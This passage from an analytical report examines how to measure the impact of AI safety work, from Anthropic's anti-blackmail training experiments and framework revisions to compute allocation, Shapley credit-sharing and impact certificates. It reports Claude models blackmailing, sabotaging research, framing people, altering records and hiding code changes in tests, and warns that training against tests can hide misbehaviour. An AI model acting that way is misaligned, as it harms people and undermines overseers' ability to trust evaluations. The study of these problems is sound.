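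The study measured how often, on average, each version of Sonnet 4 misbehaved in tests designed to elicit blackmail, research sabotage or framing somebody for a crime. The training data consists of tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Extra training | Amount of data | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of Claude resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
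| Similar examples with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Claude advising people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% or less |

In the advice data, a person has the dilemma and Claude only advises them, so the training looks quite unlike the test. It still worked as well as the largest set of test-like examples, with one twenty-eighth of the data. The quality of the answers mattered much more than the choice of topic. When Kutasov and colleagues repeated the training without the last step of their method, in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit Anthropic's written principles more closely, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

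Besides the traps, Anthropic used an automated audit that looks for many kinds of misbehaviour in other situations. Training on examples like the traps improved scores on the traps but did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit. The model trained on advice did best in the audit overall. Anthropic had already seen a similar pattern in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Training on test-like cases had brought its blackmail rate close to zero, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

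In another experiment, the team trained models on documents about Claude's principles and on stories about AIs behaving well. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement lasted through a later stage of reinforcement learning, which might have erased it.

Comparisons between released models are much weaker evidence. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the blackmail tests, but Anthropic had also changed its other training data, its reinforcement learning tasks and its rewards. Nobody can tell from that score how much any single change contributed.

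### What these experiments leave out

The row with no extra training is a poor guide to what Anthropic would have done without this research. Anthropic was unlikely to leave the misbehaviour rate at 22%, because it had identified the problem in its own safety assessment and the results were public. It had also already found that it could nearly eliminate blackmail by training on test-like cases. Compared with that training, the advice data added almost nothing on the blackmail test, and its main benefit was better behaviour elsewhere. In the earlier formula, r′ was already close to r₁ on the blackmail test, but not in the wider audit.

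The experiments also can't show whether another team would soon have found the same method. Testing that would require a copy of Anthropic without these researchers. The answer is also hard to judge because improving the model's behaviour was commercially useful. Other companies might benefit from the published method, but Kutasov and colleagues warn that it may depend on undocumented details of Anthropic's training.

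A lower score reduces risk only if the test predicts behaviour in situations that matter. If situations like the test make up a share w of those a model meets in use, then

overall rate = w × rate on the test + (1 − w) × rate elsewhere

Suppose that w, the share of situations in use that are test-like, is 5%, and that the model misbehaves in 22% of those situations and 4% of others. Its overall rate of misbehaviour is then 4.9%. Training that cuts the rate in test-like situations to 3%, without changing the rate elsewhere, lowers the overall rate to 3.95%. The company can report an 86% improvement on the test, although misbehaviour in use has fallen by only 19%. This calculation also treats all misbehaviour as equally serious. Kutasov and colleagues say that today's models aren't capable enough for blackmail to pose a catastrophic risk, so the case for the work depends on whether the training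 still works in much more powerful models.

Training on the test can even make things worse, because the company loses a warning sign and a good score may lead it to release a model it would otherwise have held back. Kutasov and colleagues therefore call the approach risky, although they think it's sensible for narrow problems, such as one particular way of tricking a model.

After reporting progress on blackmail, Anthropic looked for misbehaviour in a wider range of simulated workplaces and found agents altering records, hiding a change to code and mislabelling a transcript. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's assessment is compatible with the May experiments, in which some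 training carried over and some didn't. But it suggests that an evaluator should expect a technique to work less well outside the tests than in them, unless there's evidence to the contrary.

### Does a safety team change decisions?

A company might use every technique its safety researchers develop and still ignore them when they ask for a delay. To judge the safety team as a whole, an evaluator needs to know which decisions the company would have made differently without it.

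If a safety team makes 40 recommendations in a year and the company follows 30, but managers had already planned to do 24 of them, the team changed six decisions. A high acceptance rate could mean that the team is powerful, or that it has learned to ask only for what managers already want. Refusals show that the team asked for something the company wouldn't have done by itself. The most useful record would be a release plan that managers wrote before they saw the team's advice. An evaluator could compare it with what the company did, such as releasing the model three weeks later than planned or removing one of its abilities.

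Companies don't publish records like these. Outsiders instead get information from surveys such as the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Index 2025 Winter Anthropic* (2025), in which a company answers 34 mostly multiple-choice questions about its safety practices for a panel of experts. The answers can show that a company has a review process, but not how often the process changed anything.

Published corrections occasionally show what safety work changed. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from its models as "very low". It later found that it had overlooked the platforms on which contractors chat with its models, where filters against biological weapons had been off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic then changed its February rating to "low". Safety work clearly changed the company's published judgement,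 but it's less clear whether a rating of "low" in February would have changed a decision.

Releases are the most visible decisions. According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), Anthropic said in the registration statement for its stock-market listing that it had delayed releases and limited the initial availability of models so that safety measures could keep pace. This is better evidence than a blog post because a company has legal reasons to be careful in such a filing. But Anthropic also said that demand for its computing power had exceeded supply, which is a commercial reason to limit a model's availability. An evaluator would have to find out how long safety alone delayed the releases.

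Developments Today's *From Mocking Safety Tests to Rebuilding Them*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, says that Anthropic held back a Claude Mythos model because people might exploit its hacking abilities. The decision reportedly had a strong effect in Washington, where a senior White House official said that President Trump might order government tests of advanced models before release. If that account is right, any rules that Anthropic's decision helped bring about would later make the same decision look like mere compliance. An evaluator estimating what would have happened anyway should therefore assume the rules that would have existed if Anthropic had released the model.

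### The Superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. By May 2024 it had disbanded the team. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received close to the promised amount and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more computing power.

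If that report is accurate, the pledge had little effect on how OpenAI used its computers. Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, the share of its computing power used for safety could have shrunk, because the pledge covered only computing power secured by 2023. If a company's computing power doubles every year, 20% of the original amount is 1.25% of the total four years later.

The field probably lost less than OpenAI did. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, went to Anthropic to continue similar research and contributed to *Teaching Claude Why*. Some of the work moved to another company, just as work can move elsewhere when a funder withdraws from a research group. OpenAI lost a team that might have influenced its own models, and no outsider can say how much influence it would have had.

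### Promises that companies can rewrite

Most leading AI companies have published a safety framework, which states what dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if a model has them. A framework has counterfactual impact when it makes a company do something it would not otherwise have done, such as paying for stronger security or postponing a profitable release. Companies also have the most reason to change commitments of this kind.

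Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected every framework version he could find from twelve developers and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. AI models did much of the classification, and Zhu settled the disputed cases. Of the significant changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened, removed or relocated them. Companies also added 173 new commitments, and counting these as changes lowers the share to about 48%.

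For eight of the revisions, the company published its own account of what was new. Readers could not have identified 64% of the 392 significant changes from these accounts. For about half of those changes, the company mentioned the general kind of commitment involved, and excluding them lowers the figure to 30%. Readers could not have identified 70% of the changes that weakened commitments, compared with 52% of those that strengthened them. For example, Google DeepMind replaced a threshold that mentioned a doubling of the pace of AI research with one that had no number, and announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

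Zhu doesn't conclude that companies deliberately hid these changes. The people who write an announcement may be proudest of what they added. No other human independently checked Zhu's coding, and the AI coders often disagreed about whether an account identified a change fully or partly. They agreed much more on whether it mentioned the change at all, so the 30% figure is more reliable than the 64% figure.

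A change in a company's written safety commitments doesn't prove a change in its conduct. The company may keep running a test it no longer promises to run, or ignore a promise that remains in the text unchanged. But an evaluator who reads only the latest version will miss the promises the company removed when they became inconvenient.

The most disputed revision is version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the policy sets no conditions Anthropic must meet before releasing a model, and that the company has withdrawn its promise not to release potentially unsafe ones. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while less careful rivals carried on, the result could be "a world that is less safe". The strength of this argument depends on displacement. If a rival would release an equally dangerous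 model a week later, holding back prevents a week of harm, and the careful company may lose its influence. Holding back does much more if Anthropic is six months ahead, or if its restraint would persuade rivals or governments to act. The argument is sound in some cases, but Anthropic benefits from it and also decides when it applies.

Regulators now require some openness about revisions to safety frameworks. California makes large developers publish a changed framework within 30 days, with a justification, and the European Union's code of practice calls for a changelog. Zhu found no sign that these duties had made companies' accounts of their revisions more complete. Companies left 60% of changes unidentified in the three revisions before California's law took effect and 67% in the five after it, but eight revisions are too few to show an effect either way. Zhu proposes that companies list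 every significant change and its direction. A marked-up copy of the old text comes close to such a list. The one Anthropic published for version 3.1 of its framework showed all five significant changes, while the two written summaries left out two of them.

In the newest set of promises, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, six AI and chip companies agreed to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, have internal teams check that safety controls work, and let independent auditors assess the results. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that the companies must have the teams and auditors in place by 31 December. A company that already has a safety team can meet the team requirement without doing anything new, so the number of teams at the end of the year will be a poor measure of the accord's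 impact. Evaluators could learn more by recording now what each company's team can inspect and whether it can stop a release, then checking again in a year.

### Where the computing power comes from

The accord contains no figure for how much computing power should go to safety research. Even if it did, the effect would depend on what that computing power would otherwise have been used for. Gan compares two sources of computing power in a mathematical model of a single AI company. If the company takes it from customers, they get less service but AI progress continues at the same speed. If the company takes it from capability research, more powerful models arrive later, and safety researchers have longer to prepare for them.

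At first, the company gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. At that rate it takes 18 months to go from an AI that can do a programmer's job to one that outperforms the best human experts at everything. The hazard, meaning the chance per month of losing control of AI, is

hazard = (h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

The danger from a month's use of a model of a given ability is h, and the danger of creating a more capable one is k. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces every later danger by the same proportion. Slower AI progress gives S more time to grow but also means more months of exposure to h at each level of ability.

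Extra computing power for safety has diminishing returns. Half of safety learning continues without dedicated computing power, and the other half grows with the square root of the share of computing power given to safety. Doubling that share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

Gan then supposes that customers give up enough service to raise safety's share of the company's computing power to 14.8%, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 57.7%. The table shows the approximate effect of moving one more percentage point into safety.

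| Source of the extra point | Fall in the chance of catastrophe | Service that customers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 1.4 points | 1.3% |
| Capability research, if its chips can serve customers once the research is finished | 1.8 points | 2.1% |
| Capability research, if its chips can't serve customers afterwards | 1.8 points | 1.2% |

The losses are shares of all the service that customers would have received in the original 18 months. Taking the point from capability research does more for safety, because each point delays the final model by about 0.11 months. But the delay also makes customers wait longer for better models and, if the research chips can be switched to serving them, for a large increase in capacity. For the same gain in safety, customers lose less service if the points come from them when the chips can be switched, and from capability research when they can't.

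If the company does most of the extra safety research early, the chance of catastrophe falls to 51% instead of 57.7% for the same total loss of service. This is because knowledge gained early reduces the danger for longer, and customers lose less early on, when there are fewer chips and the models are weaker.

These numbers follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan estimates how well safety research works from the same example, in which a safety regime cuts the risk to 40%, by treating that regime as a 12-month pause at the start. The model also assumes that the danger ends with the 18-month development period, that safety knowledge never goes out of date, and that a regulator can see and enforce how the company divides its chips. It represents rivals only by a rule that no stage may slip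 by more than 12 months, so they don't respond to the company's choices.

Changing some of these assumptions can reverse the result. If safety research is less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes, slowing capability research reduces the danger less than taking the same computing power from customers does, because the extra exposure outweighs the extra learning. Safety research may also improve capabilities, as RLHF did, which would remove some of the delay.

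The answer also changes if capability research starts with more than 64% of the computing power, because each percentage point taken from it then causes less delay. Anthropic's accounts suggest that at least 73% of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes that extra safety research at Anthropic should take computing power from capability research. But the 73% includes free users and internal use, so the share for research could be below 64%.

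Outsiders can't yet tell where a company gets the computing power to expand its safety research. Anthropic has estimated that about 6% of its research computing power went to safety, but the figure covers a single week and relies on approximate labels. The company manages its chips as one pool and doesn't assess them by individual workload. If the 6% became 12%, an evaluator would still need to know whether the additional computing power had been taken from customers or from capability researchers.

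## Dividing the credit for a shared result

When several organisations contribute to the same piece of safety work, their counterfactual impacts don't add up to the value of the result. Suppose two funders each pay half the cost of a project worth 100, and the project would collapse if either withdrew. Each funder has a counterfactual impact of 100, for a total of 200. Now suppose that either funder would have paid the whole cost if the other had declined. Each then has an impact of 0, although the project is still worth 100.

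Both calculations are correct, but adding the two funders' figures together gives the wrong total. A reader who totals their annual reports would count the project twice in the first case and conclude that nobody achieved anything in the second.

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides a joint result into shares that always add up to the total. Imagine the contributors joining a project one at a time. Each gets credit for the value that their arrival adds, and the Shapley value is the average of this credit over every possible order of arrival. For contributor i,

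φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of contributors, and the sum runs over every group S that doesn't include i. Each group has |S| members and could produce value v(S) by itself. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

If both funders are necessary, the first to arrive adds 0 and the second adds 100. Each arrives second in half of the possible orders, so each gets a credit of 50. If either funder alone would have been enough, the first adds 100 and the second adds 0, and each again gets 50.

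Contributors get different shares of the credit when their contributions differ. Suppose a research team could produce work worth 10 in its spare time. A funder's money raises this to 70, and a mentor then raises it to 100. The mentor adds nothing unless the team has money to work full time, and neither the money nor the mentor achieves anything without the team.

| Order of arrival | Team adds | Funder adds | Mentor adds |
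|---|---|---|---|
| Team, funder, mentor | 10 | 60 | 30 |
| Team, mentor, funder | 10 | 90 | 0 |
| Funder, team, mentor | 70 | 0 | 30 |
| Funder, mentor, team | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Mentor, team, funder | 10 | 90 | 0 |
| Mentor, funder, team | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **50** | **40** | **10** |

The counterfactual impacts are 100 for the team, 90 for the funder and 30 for the mentor, or 220 in total.

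The Shapley value requires more estimates of what would have happened otherwise than counterfactual impact does, because an evaluator needs to know what every possible group of contributors would have achieved. Three contributors can form seven groups, and ten can form 1,023. Only one of these groups ever exists, so the evaluator has to guess what the others would have achieved.

### Which number should a funder maximise?

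Sempere (2019) argues in *Shapley values* that funders who each maximise their counterfactual impact can do less good together than funders who maximise their Shapley values. In one example, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Project P costs $2,000 and produces 15 units of good, while projects Q and R cost $1,000 each and produce 10 units each. If Alice and Bob both fund P, each has a counterfactual impact of 15. If one funds Q and the other funds R, they produce 20 units in total, but each has a counterfactual impact of only 10. Their Shapley values are 7.5 each in the first case and 10 each in the second, so maximising Shapley values would lead them to the better outcome.

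But what Alice's $1,000 adds depends on what Bob does. If Bob is giving to R, her money adds 10 units at Q and nothing at a half-funded P, so counterfactual reasoning also favors Q. If Bob has already paid for half of P, her money adds 15 units there and 10 at Q. Choosing Q because her Shapley value is 10 there and only 7.5 at P would then waste Bob's money and leave the world with 10 units instead of 15. A more careful Shapley calculation would treat Bob's payment as fixed, but then Alice is the only person left to decide, and her Shapley value is the same as her counterfactual impact.

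Sempere is right that Alice and Bob can get stuck with the worse outcome. If each expects the other to give to P, both will do so, and the total will be 15 units instead of 20. They can avoid this by talking before either has paid and comparing the two totals.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argues against choosing actions by one's share of the credit. A hundred miners are trapped, and any four people can save them by standing on a platform. Five people are available, one of whom could instead save ten other lives alone. If that person joins three others on the platform, an equal share of the credit is 25 lives. A Shapley calculation for all five rescuers gives 20. Both figures are more than ten, but the right choice is to leave the miners to the other four and save the ten.

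Shapley values assign blame better than counterfactual impact does. Suppose ten people each release a copy of a dangerous AI model, and the first copy does all the damage. The damage would still have happened if any one of them had not released a copy, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero. Sempere's method, which uses Shapley values, gives each person a tenth of the blame.

Shapley values can also be odd. If three equally good applicants compete for a job worth 100, the employer's Shapley value is 75 and each applicant's is 8.33, including the two who don't get the job. The values also depend on whom the evaluator counts as a separate contributor. In another of Sempere's examples, a state government vaccinates 3 million people, and a charity's reminders bring in 500,000 more. The charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one contributor, but only about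 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies that are all necessary.

A funder choosing between grants should compare them by their counterfactual impact, given what other funders have committed to, and should plan jointly with those still deciding. Large funders also need to consider how their choices will affect what others expect of them next year.

Shares are more useful in public reports, because readers will add up several funders' figures. A share doesn't show whether the money was necessary, so the funder should also publish an estimate of its counterfactual impact.

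Credit also has to be divided when it is used to set rewards. If two funders were both necessary for a result worth 100, paying each its counterfactual impact would cost 200. Two interchangeable funders would get nothing, since either alone would have been enough, and this would discourage both from trying. But contributors could game rewards based on the Shapley value. If one of two necessary funders splits into two organisations that must both approve the grant, their combined share rises from a half to two thirds.

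### How impact investors divide results

Impact investors rarely use Shapley values. *Attribution in Results Measurement* (Vosmer and de Bruijn, 2017) was written for the Donor Committee for Enterprise Development, a forum of aid agencies. Vosmer and de Bruijn interviewed 27 fund managers, development finance institutions and industry networks, and found no agreed definition of attribution. Some investors confused it with contribution, which means reporting all the results of a project they helped to fund. Others thought it should include additionality.

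The best-known way to divide results is by each funder's share of the financing. An investor who owns 10% of a company claims 10% of its results, and so does a lender whose loan equals 10% of the company's assets. If everyone applies the same rule to the same pool of capital, the shares can't add up to more than 100%.

But this rule doesn't account for timing. If the first investor's $100,000 leads others to put in $900,000, the first investor still gets only 10% of the credit. An investor who buys a 10% stake from another shareholder also gets 10% of the credit, although the company receives no new money. The rule also leaves out advice, which may cost little and make a large difference. The African fund manager Phatisa planned to include it by valuing its staff's hours at consultants' rates.

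Other investors adjusted the rule in ways that could bring back double counting. In 2017, the Dutch development bank FMO gave its private equity investments twice the weight of its loans. The International Finance Corporation, part of the World Bank Group, claimed all of a company's expected results if it held at least 10% of the equity. Under that rule, ten shareholders with 10% each could all have claimed the same jobs.

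Most fund managers had little reason to do better, since all but two told Vosmer and de Bruijn that their investors had never formally asked for attributed results. One interviewee did see the problem, saying "it can't be that we claim that we jointly saved three planets today".

### Money that development banks "mobilise"

Development banks also count the private money invested alongside their own. They "mobilised" $278.5 billion in 2024, including $108.7 billion in low- and middle-income countries, according to the MDB Task Force on Mobilization's *Mobilization of Private Finance by Multilateral Development Banks and Development Finance Institutions* (2026).

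The banks arranged 51% of the $108.7 billion directly, for example by bringing another lender into a deal. The other 49% is "indirect", meaning that no development bank had an active or direct role in securing it. The Task Force attributes this money to the banks because of a "halo-effect", where their early support makes a project look safer, but it acknowledges that the connection is less concrete.

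Suppose a solar farm costs $100 million. A development bank lends $20 million and persuades a commercial bank to lend $30 million, and the company building the farm supplies the remaining $50 million. The development bank reports $80 million of mobilised finance, including the company's own $50 million. If the company would have built the farm anyway with a different loan, the development bank mobilised none of this money.

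When several development banks support the same project, they divide credit for the private money among themselves in proportion to their commitments. This largely prevents double counting within the group, but it doesn't show whether the private investors would have invested without any of the banks.

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, also divides credit for private investment among public funders, but it uses different rules and covers a different set of institutions. Its *Private Finance Mobilisation Report 2026* puts the 2024 total at $77 billion. James and Paxton (2024), in *Crowding in*, find the OECD's method less persuasive than the banks' because it assumes that all the private investment in a deal is due to the public money.

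Money that a funder attracts, like money that it displaces, has an alternative use. In Sempere's example, a charity spends $1 million on mosquito nets, which leads a foundation to add $400,000 that it would otherwise have spent on something half as valuable. The charity's counterfactual impact is $1 million + $400,000 − $200,000 = $1.2 million, and its Shapley value is $1.1 million.

### Manifund's 53-fold return

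Manifund credited Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's grant, divided that by what Timaeus had raised in 2023, and applied the result to its regrantors' $143,200:

(20% × $160 million) / $599,700 = 53.4

53.4 × $143,200 = $7.6 million

Manifund calls the 20% conservative because roughly half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus. Manifund also assumes that Timaeus would have sold the same fraction of its "impact equity" every year, so a 53-fold rise in funding implies a 53-fold rise in value. But a startup that keeps selling shares dilutes its early investors. If Timaeus had sold 20% of itself each year, the stakes from 2023 would have shrunk to 0.8³, or 51%, of their original size after the 2026 round.

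Coefficient guaranteed Resolution $108 million of the $160 million. The other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs.

| Assumption | Return | Value of the $143,200 |
|---|---|---|
| Manifund's calculation | 53 times | $7.6 million |
| Timaeus gets half the credit for Resolution | 133 times | $19.1 million |
| Only the guaranteed $108 million counts | 36 times | $5.2 million |
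| Timaeus sells 20% of itself each year | 27 times | $3.9 million |

Manifund had spent $5.2 million on all its regranting and concluded that this one grant paid for the whole programme. That conclusion holds in the second row, but the grant only roughly covers the total in the third and falls short in the fourth.

All four rows also assume that a bigger grant means more impact. Resolution says its pay is well above the norm for nonprofits. If it doubled salaries and Coefficient Giving covered the cost, the regrantors' return would rise without any extra research. Coefficient has been encouraging the organisations it funds to consider larger budgets for computing power and pay. It expected to commit about six times as much to AI safety in 2026 as in 2024, so part of the 53-fold growth reflects the funder's larger budget. Resolution announced the grant in July 2026, too recently for anyone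 to judge the research it will fund.

The value also falls if another funder would have paid anyway. Suppose that funder would certainly have paid three months later, delaying everything that followed, including the merger, by the same amount. If work loses 2% of its value for each month of delay, bringing $32 million of funding forward is worth about $1.9 million.

Manifund argues that three months could matter a great deal, because in a forecast called *AI 2040* the leading AI company has a three-month lead when it fully automates AI research. But starting a project three months earlier in 2023 helps at that point only if the project is still three months ahead of where it would otherwise have been. If a shortage of computing power or senior staff later delays the project regardless of when it started, the early start may have saved no time.

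Including the rest of Manifund's grants changes the return more than any of this. If every other grant had achieved nothing, $7.6 million on a budget of $5.2 million would be a return of 1.5 times rather than 53. After dilution, the programme would have lost a quarter of its money. Some other grants clearly did achieve something. Manifund estimates a tenfold return on $335,000 for Apollo Research, although this came after $2 million from other funders and the estimate depends on a guess about a later investment round. Manifund chose its "top hits" by asking an AI model to rank its grants in hindsight, then including six of the top eight. A fair total would also subtract any harm the other grants did.

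Manifund's method assigns a return of about $24 million to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $455,000. It divides the return among the 2023 donors in proportion to how much they gave, but MATS, which trained Timaeus's co-founder, could also claim part of the same success, and so could Coefficient. If each organisation claimed everything that depended on its help, the total claimed could be several times what Resolution achieves.

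### Paying for results afterwards

Manifund would like early funders to receive real money for grants like this one. With impact certificates, a project's founder sells shares in its future impact to investors, who hope to make a profit. Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Markets* compares this to venture capital for charity. If the project succeeds, a philanthropist or foundation buys the shares, which is called retroactive funding because the payment comes after the result. If the project fails, the investors lose their money.

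Suppose each project costs $10,000, and investors can pick projects with a one in four chance of success. If a foundation pays $60,000 for the certificates of each successful project, investors spend $40,000 on four projects and make an average profit of $20,000. A foundation that chose equally well could have funded all four itself for $40,000. The certificates save it money only if fewer than one in six of its own choices would have succeeded. They may also save it the work of choosing.

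The blog Astral Codex Ten and the prediction market company Manifold Markets tried this in 2023 with small projects related to forecasting. Investors put $33,220 into 18 projects. Six months later, five judges valued each project, and the organisers offered to buy the certificates at the median valuation. At those prices, only one project made a profit. The organisers then raised their offers for two others they liked, for a total of about $31,000.

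The profitable project was a university course on rationality, whose only investor had paid $300 and received $7,500. The teacher had sold all the shares and so received none of the reward.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Market Mini-Grants Results*, investors put the most money, about $8,000, into a project the judges hadn't really wanted. Nobody invested in a news site that the judges later valued at $6,000, because its founder had asked for a valuation of $20,000. The judges also disagreed. One valued an unfinished project at $50,000, while the median valuation was $1,000. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, gave the trial four out of ten.

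Later trials didn't solve these problems. In early 2024, Manifund reviewed three more certificate programmes and found no case where certificates had led to better funding decisions. In one programme, the best projects had received no upfront money from investors, so an ordinary prize would have worked as well. In another, investors put about $50,000 into 12 projects, but about $17,000 of that came from small budgets a donor had funded to attract more investors, so a philanthropist still bore part of the risk.

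Buyers have been scarce too. In a comment on *Retroactive funding for alignment*, a founder of another certificate platform says they tried for about two years but found no more retroactive funders after the crypto exchange FTX collapsed. The cryptocurrency network Optimism has run seven rounds of retroactive funding, but it rewards work on its own network, where the benefits are easier to see than a reduction in AI risk.

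A reader of Manifund's post on Timaeus proposes a simpler scheme. If a small funder gives a project $50,000 and Coefficient later gives it $500,000, the project would repay the small funder's $50,000 out of Coefficient's grant. Small funders would then want to back projects that Coefficient was likely to support. Like speculation grants, this scheme mainly rewards funding projects quickly.

### Profits from harmful projects

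Investors in certificates share in a project's success but don't pay for any harm it does. A certificate in a disastrous project is worth nothing, the same as one in a project that had no effect. *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* warns that people could therefore profit by funding work that everyone expects to do harm.

Suppose a project costs $50,000 and has a 10% chance of doing $1 million of good and a 90% chance of doing $500,000 of harm. On average it does $350,000 of net harm, not counting its cost. But if a foundation will pay $1 million for a success, the certificates are worth $100,000 at the start, so investors expect to double their money.

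Foundations could refuse to reward projects that looked harmful at the outset, but a lucky success looks like a sensible bet in hindsight, and a single careless buyer can keep a certificate's price high. Ordinary grants have a similar weakness, since a bad project needs only one funder who likes it. Certificates worsen this weakness by rewarding gambles whose results vary widely. The team behind one certificate platform replied that prize contests already carry the same risk, and that the benefits of finding new projects outweigh it.

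One proposed remedy is to make investors put down a deposit, which they lose if the project does harm. In this example, a deposit of about $56,000 would remove the expected profit:

0.1 × $1 million − 0.9 × $56,000 − $50,000 ≈ 0

Another proposal is compulsory insurance that pays for the full damage, with insurers setting the price in advance. Both remedies need a panel that can recognise harm when it happens. Researchers still disagree about whether RLHF, which OpenAI was developing in 2017, made AI more or less dangerous. A panel might therefore have had to hold investors' deposits for years without knowing whether to return them.

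## Estimating impact before a grant is made

Impact certificates reward a project after it has succeeded, but most funders have to decide while it is still a proposal. In the year to March 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund received 878 applications and funded 263, with grants averaging about $35,000. One of its managers guessed that colleagues do an explicit calculation for 5–20% of grants.

Another manager more often compares an application with a "break-even" grant, one that is only just worth making. Suppose the break-even grant costs $25,000 and an applicant wants $60,000. The manager asks whether five grants like this one would do more good than twelve break-even grants, which would also cost $300,000. The manager then doesn't need to estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

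The fund then turns these judgements into scores. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023), a manager rates each application from −5 to +5, colleagues may add ratings, and the fund makes the grant if the average is above a threshold. The threshold rose from 2.0 to 2.5 in late 2022 and to 2.9 in 2023, as money became scarcer. Managers mostly try to judge whether an application will clear the threshold, so they score carefully only near it. A proposal that scores 4 isn't necessarily twice as good as one that scores 2.

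### Microdooms

Some donors want an absolute figure, so they count in microdooms. Averting one microdoom means lowering the chance of an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by one in a million. A simple model estimates how many microdooms one more safety worker averts. It supposes that a workforce of 100,000 would lower the chance of catastrophe by 20 percentage points, and that the benefit grows with the logarithm of the workforce, so each new person adds less than the one before. If n people already work in the field, the next one averts about

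0.2 / (n × ln 100,000)

The estimate is 50 microdooms if the field has 350 people and 5 if it has 3,500. With 3,500 people, it falls to 0.5 if the full workforce would lower the chance by only 2 percentage points.

Sempere's *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (2026), written several years before its publication, divides the field's total cost by the amount of risk the field has removed. If 2,000 people have worked for five years at $100,000 a year, the total cost is $1 billion. The table keeps that cost fixed and varies only the amount of risk removed, within the range that Sempere considers plausible.

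| How much the field has lowered the chance of catastrophe | Cost per microdoom | Microdooms per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percentage points | $50,000 | 20 |
| 0.2 points | $500,000 | 2 |
| 0.01 points | $10 million | 0.1 |

Sempere suggests that funders should be eager to fund projects that cost less than about $54,000 per microdoom. At that price, the people trying to prevent existential catastrophes could remove all the risk with the money they had when Sempere made the estimate. Sempere would always reject a project that costs more than about $30 million per microdoom. The first and last rows of the table differ only in a guess that nobody can check, but by these limits the first is an excellent investment and the last is a poor one that the upper limit still allows.

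When Sempere varies all the inputs together, the cost ranges from $18,000 to $12.5 million per microdoom. A few runs in which the field achieves almost nothing raise the average cost to $938 million. Averaging the microdooms per $1 million instead gives 13.6, or about $74,000 each. A funder with a fixed budget should use the second average, because it gives the expected impact of the money.

Both figures are too favourable in one respect, because the model counts only benefits. Sempere isn't sure the field has done more good than harm. The model also estimates the average value of past work, and the next grant could be worth much less.

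Microdooms can also make almost any price seem reasonable. With 8 billion people alive, averting one microdoom saves 8,000 lives on average. GiveWell's top charities save a life for roughly $5,000, so averting a microdoom would seem to be worth $40 million. Sempere argues that a funder choosing between safety projects should instead ask what the same money would buy from other safety projects. Sempere would pay $6,000 for good headphones if there were no alternative, for example, but excellent ones cost less than $500.

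### Could there be a public charity evaluator?

GiveWell publishes its calculations, so donors to global health can check them and put in their own assumptions. In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Trazzi (2025) asked whether anyone did the same for AI safety, for example by estimating how much $10 million for a particular organisation would reduce the risk of extinction. Michael Dickens replied that nobody could do this with anything close to GiveWell's rigour. He said rough estimates were possible, but readers would disagree about the inputs, which would completely change the results. He still wanted people to publish more rough estimates.

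Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy and had previously worked at GiveWell, thought the estimates would go out of date too quickly. Zabel said one study that GiveWell relies on took eight years, while a safety research area can come into and go out of fashion much faster. Zabel also doubted that many donors would use the results. Austin Chen of Manifund pointed out that large funders have little reason to publish their own analyses, and that an independent evaluator would have to criticise people in a small, close-knit field.

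Zabel's point about donors has weakened since then, because people with new wealth from AI companies are looking for advice. The disagreement about inputs is harder to deal with. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, suggested that an evaluator state a set of assumptions and estimate what an extra $1 million would achieve if they were true. Someone who expects dangerous AI in three years would then use different estimates from someone who expects it in twenty. Such an evaluator couldn't give donors a single ranking, but it could tell them which grants look good under several sets of assumptions.

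In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025) estimated the value per dollar of video channels. They multiplied the minutes people watched by ratings of the audience, how well the message came across, and how far the evaluator agreed with it, then divided by cost. Good channels scored 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar.

Trazzi's own short videos scored 18. Trazzi replied that with the right data they would score 389. Part of the gap came from a disagreement about cost. Trazzi counted four weeks of grant-funded work at $8,000, while Abramovitch counted 13 weeks, paid or unpaid, at $26,000. With Abramovitch's cost and Trazzi's viewing figures, the score would be about 120, still more than six times the original.

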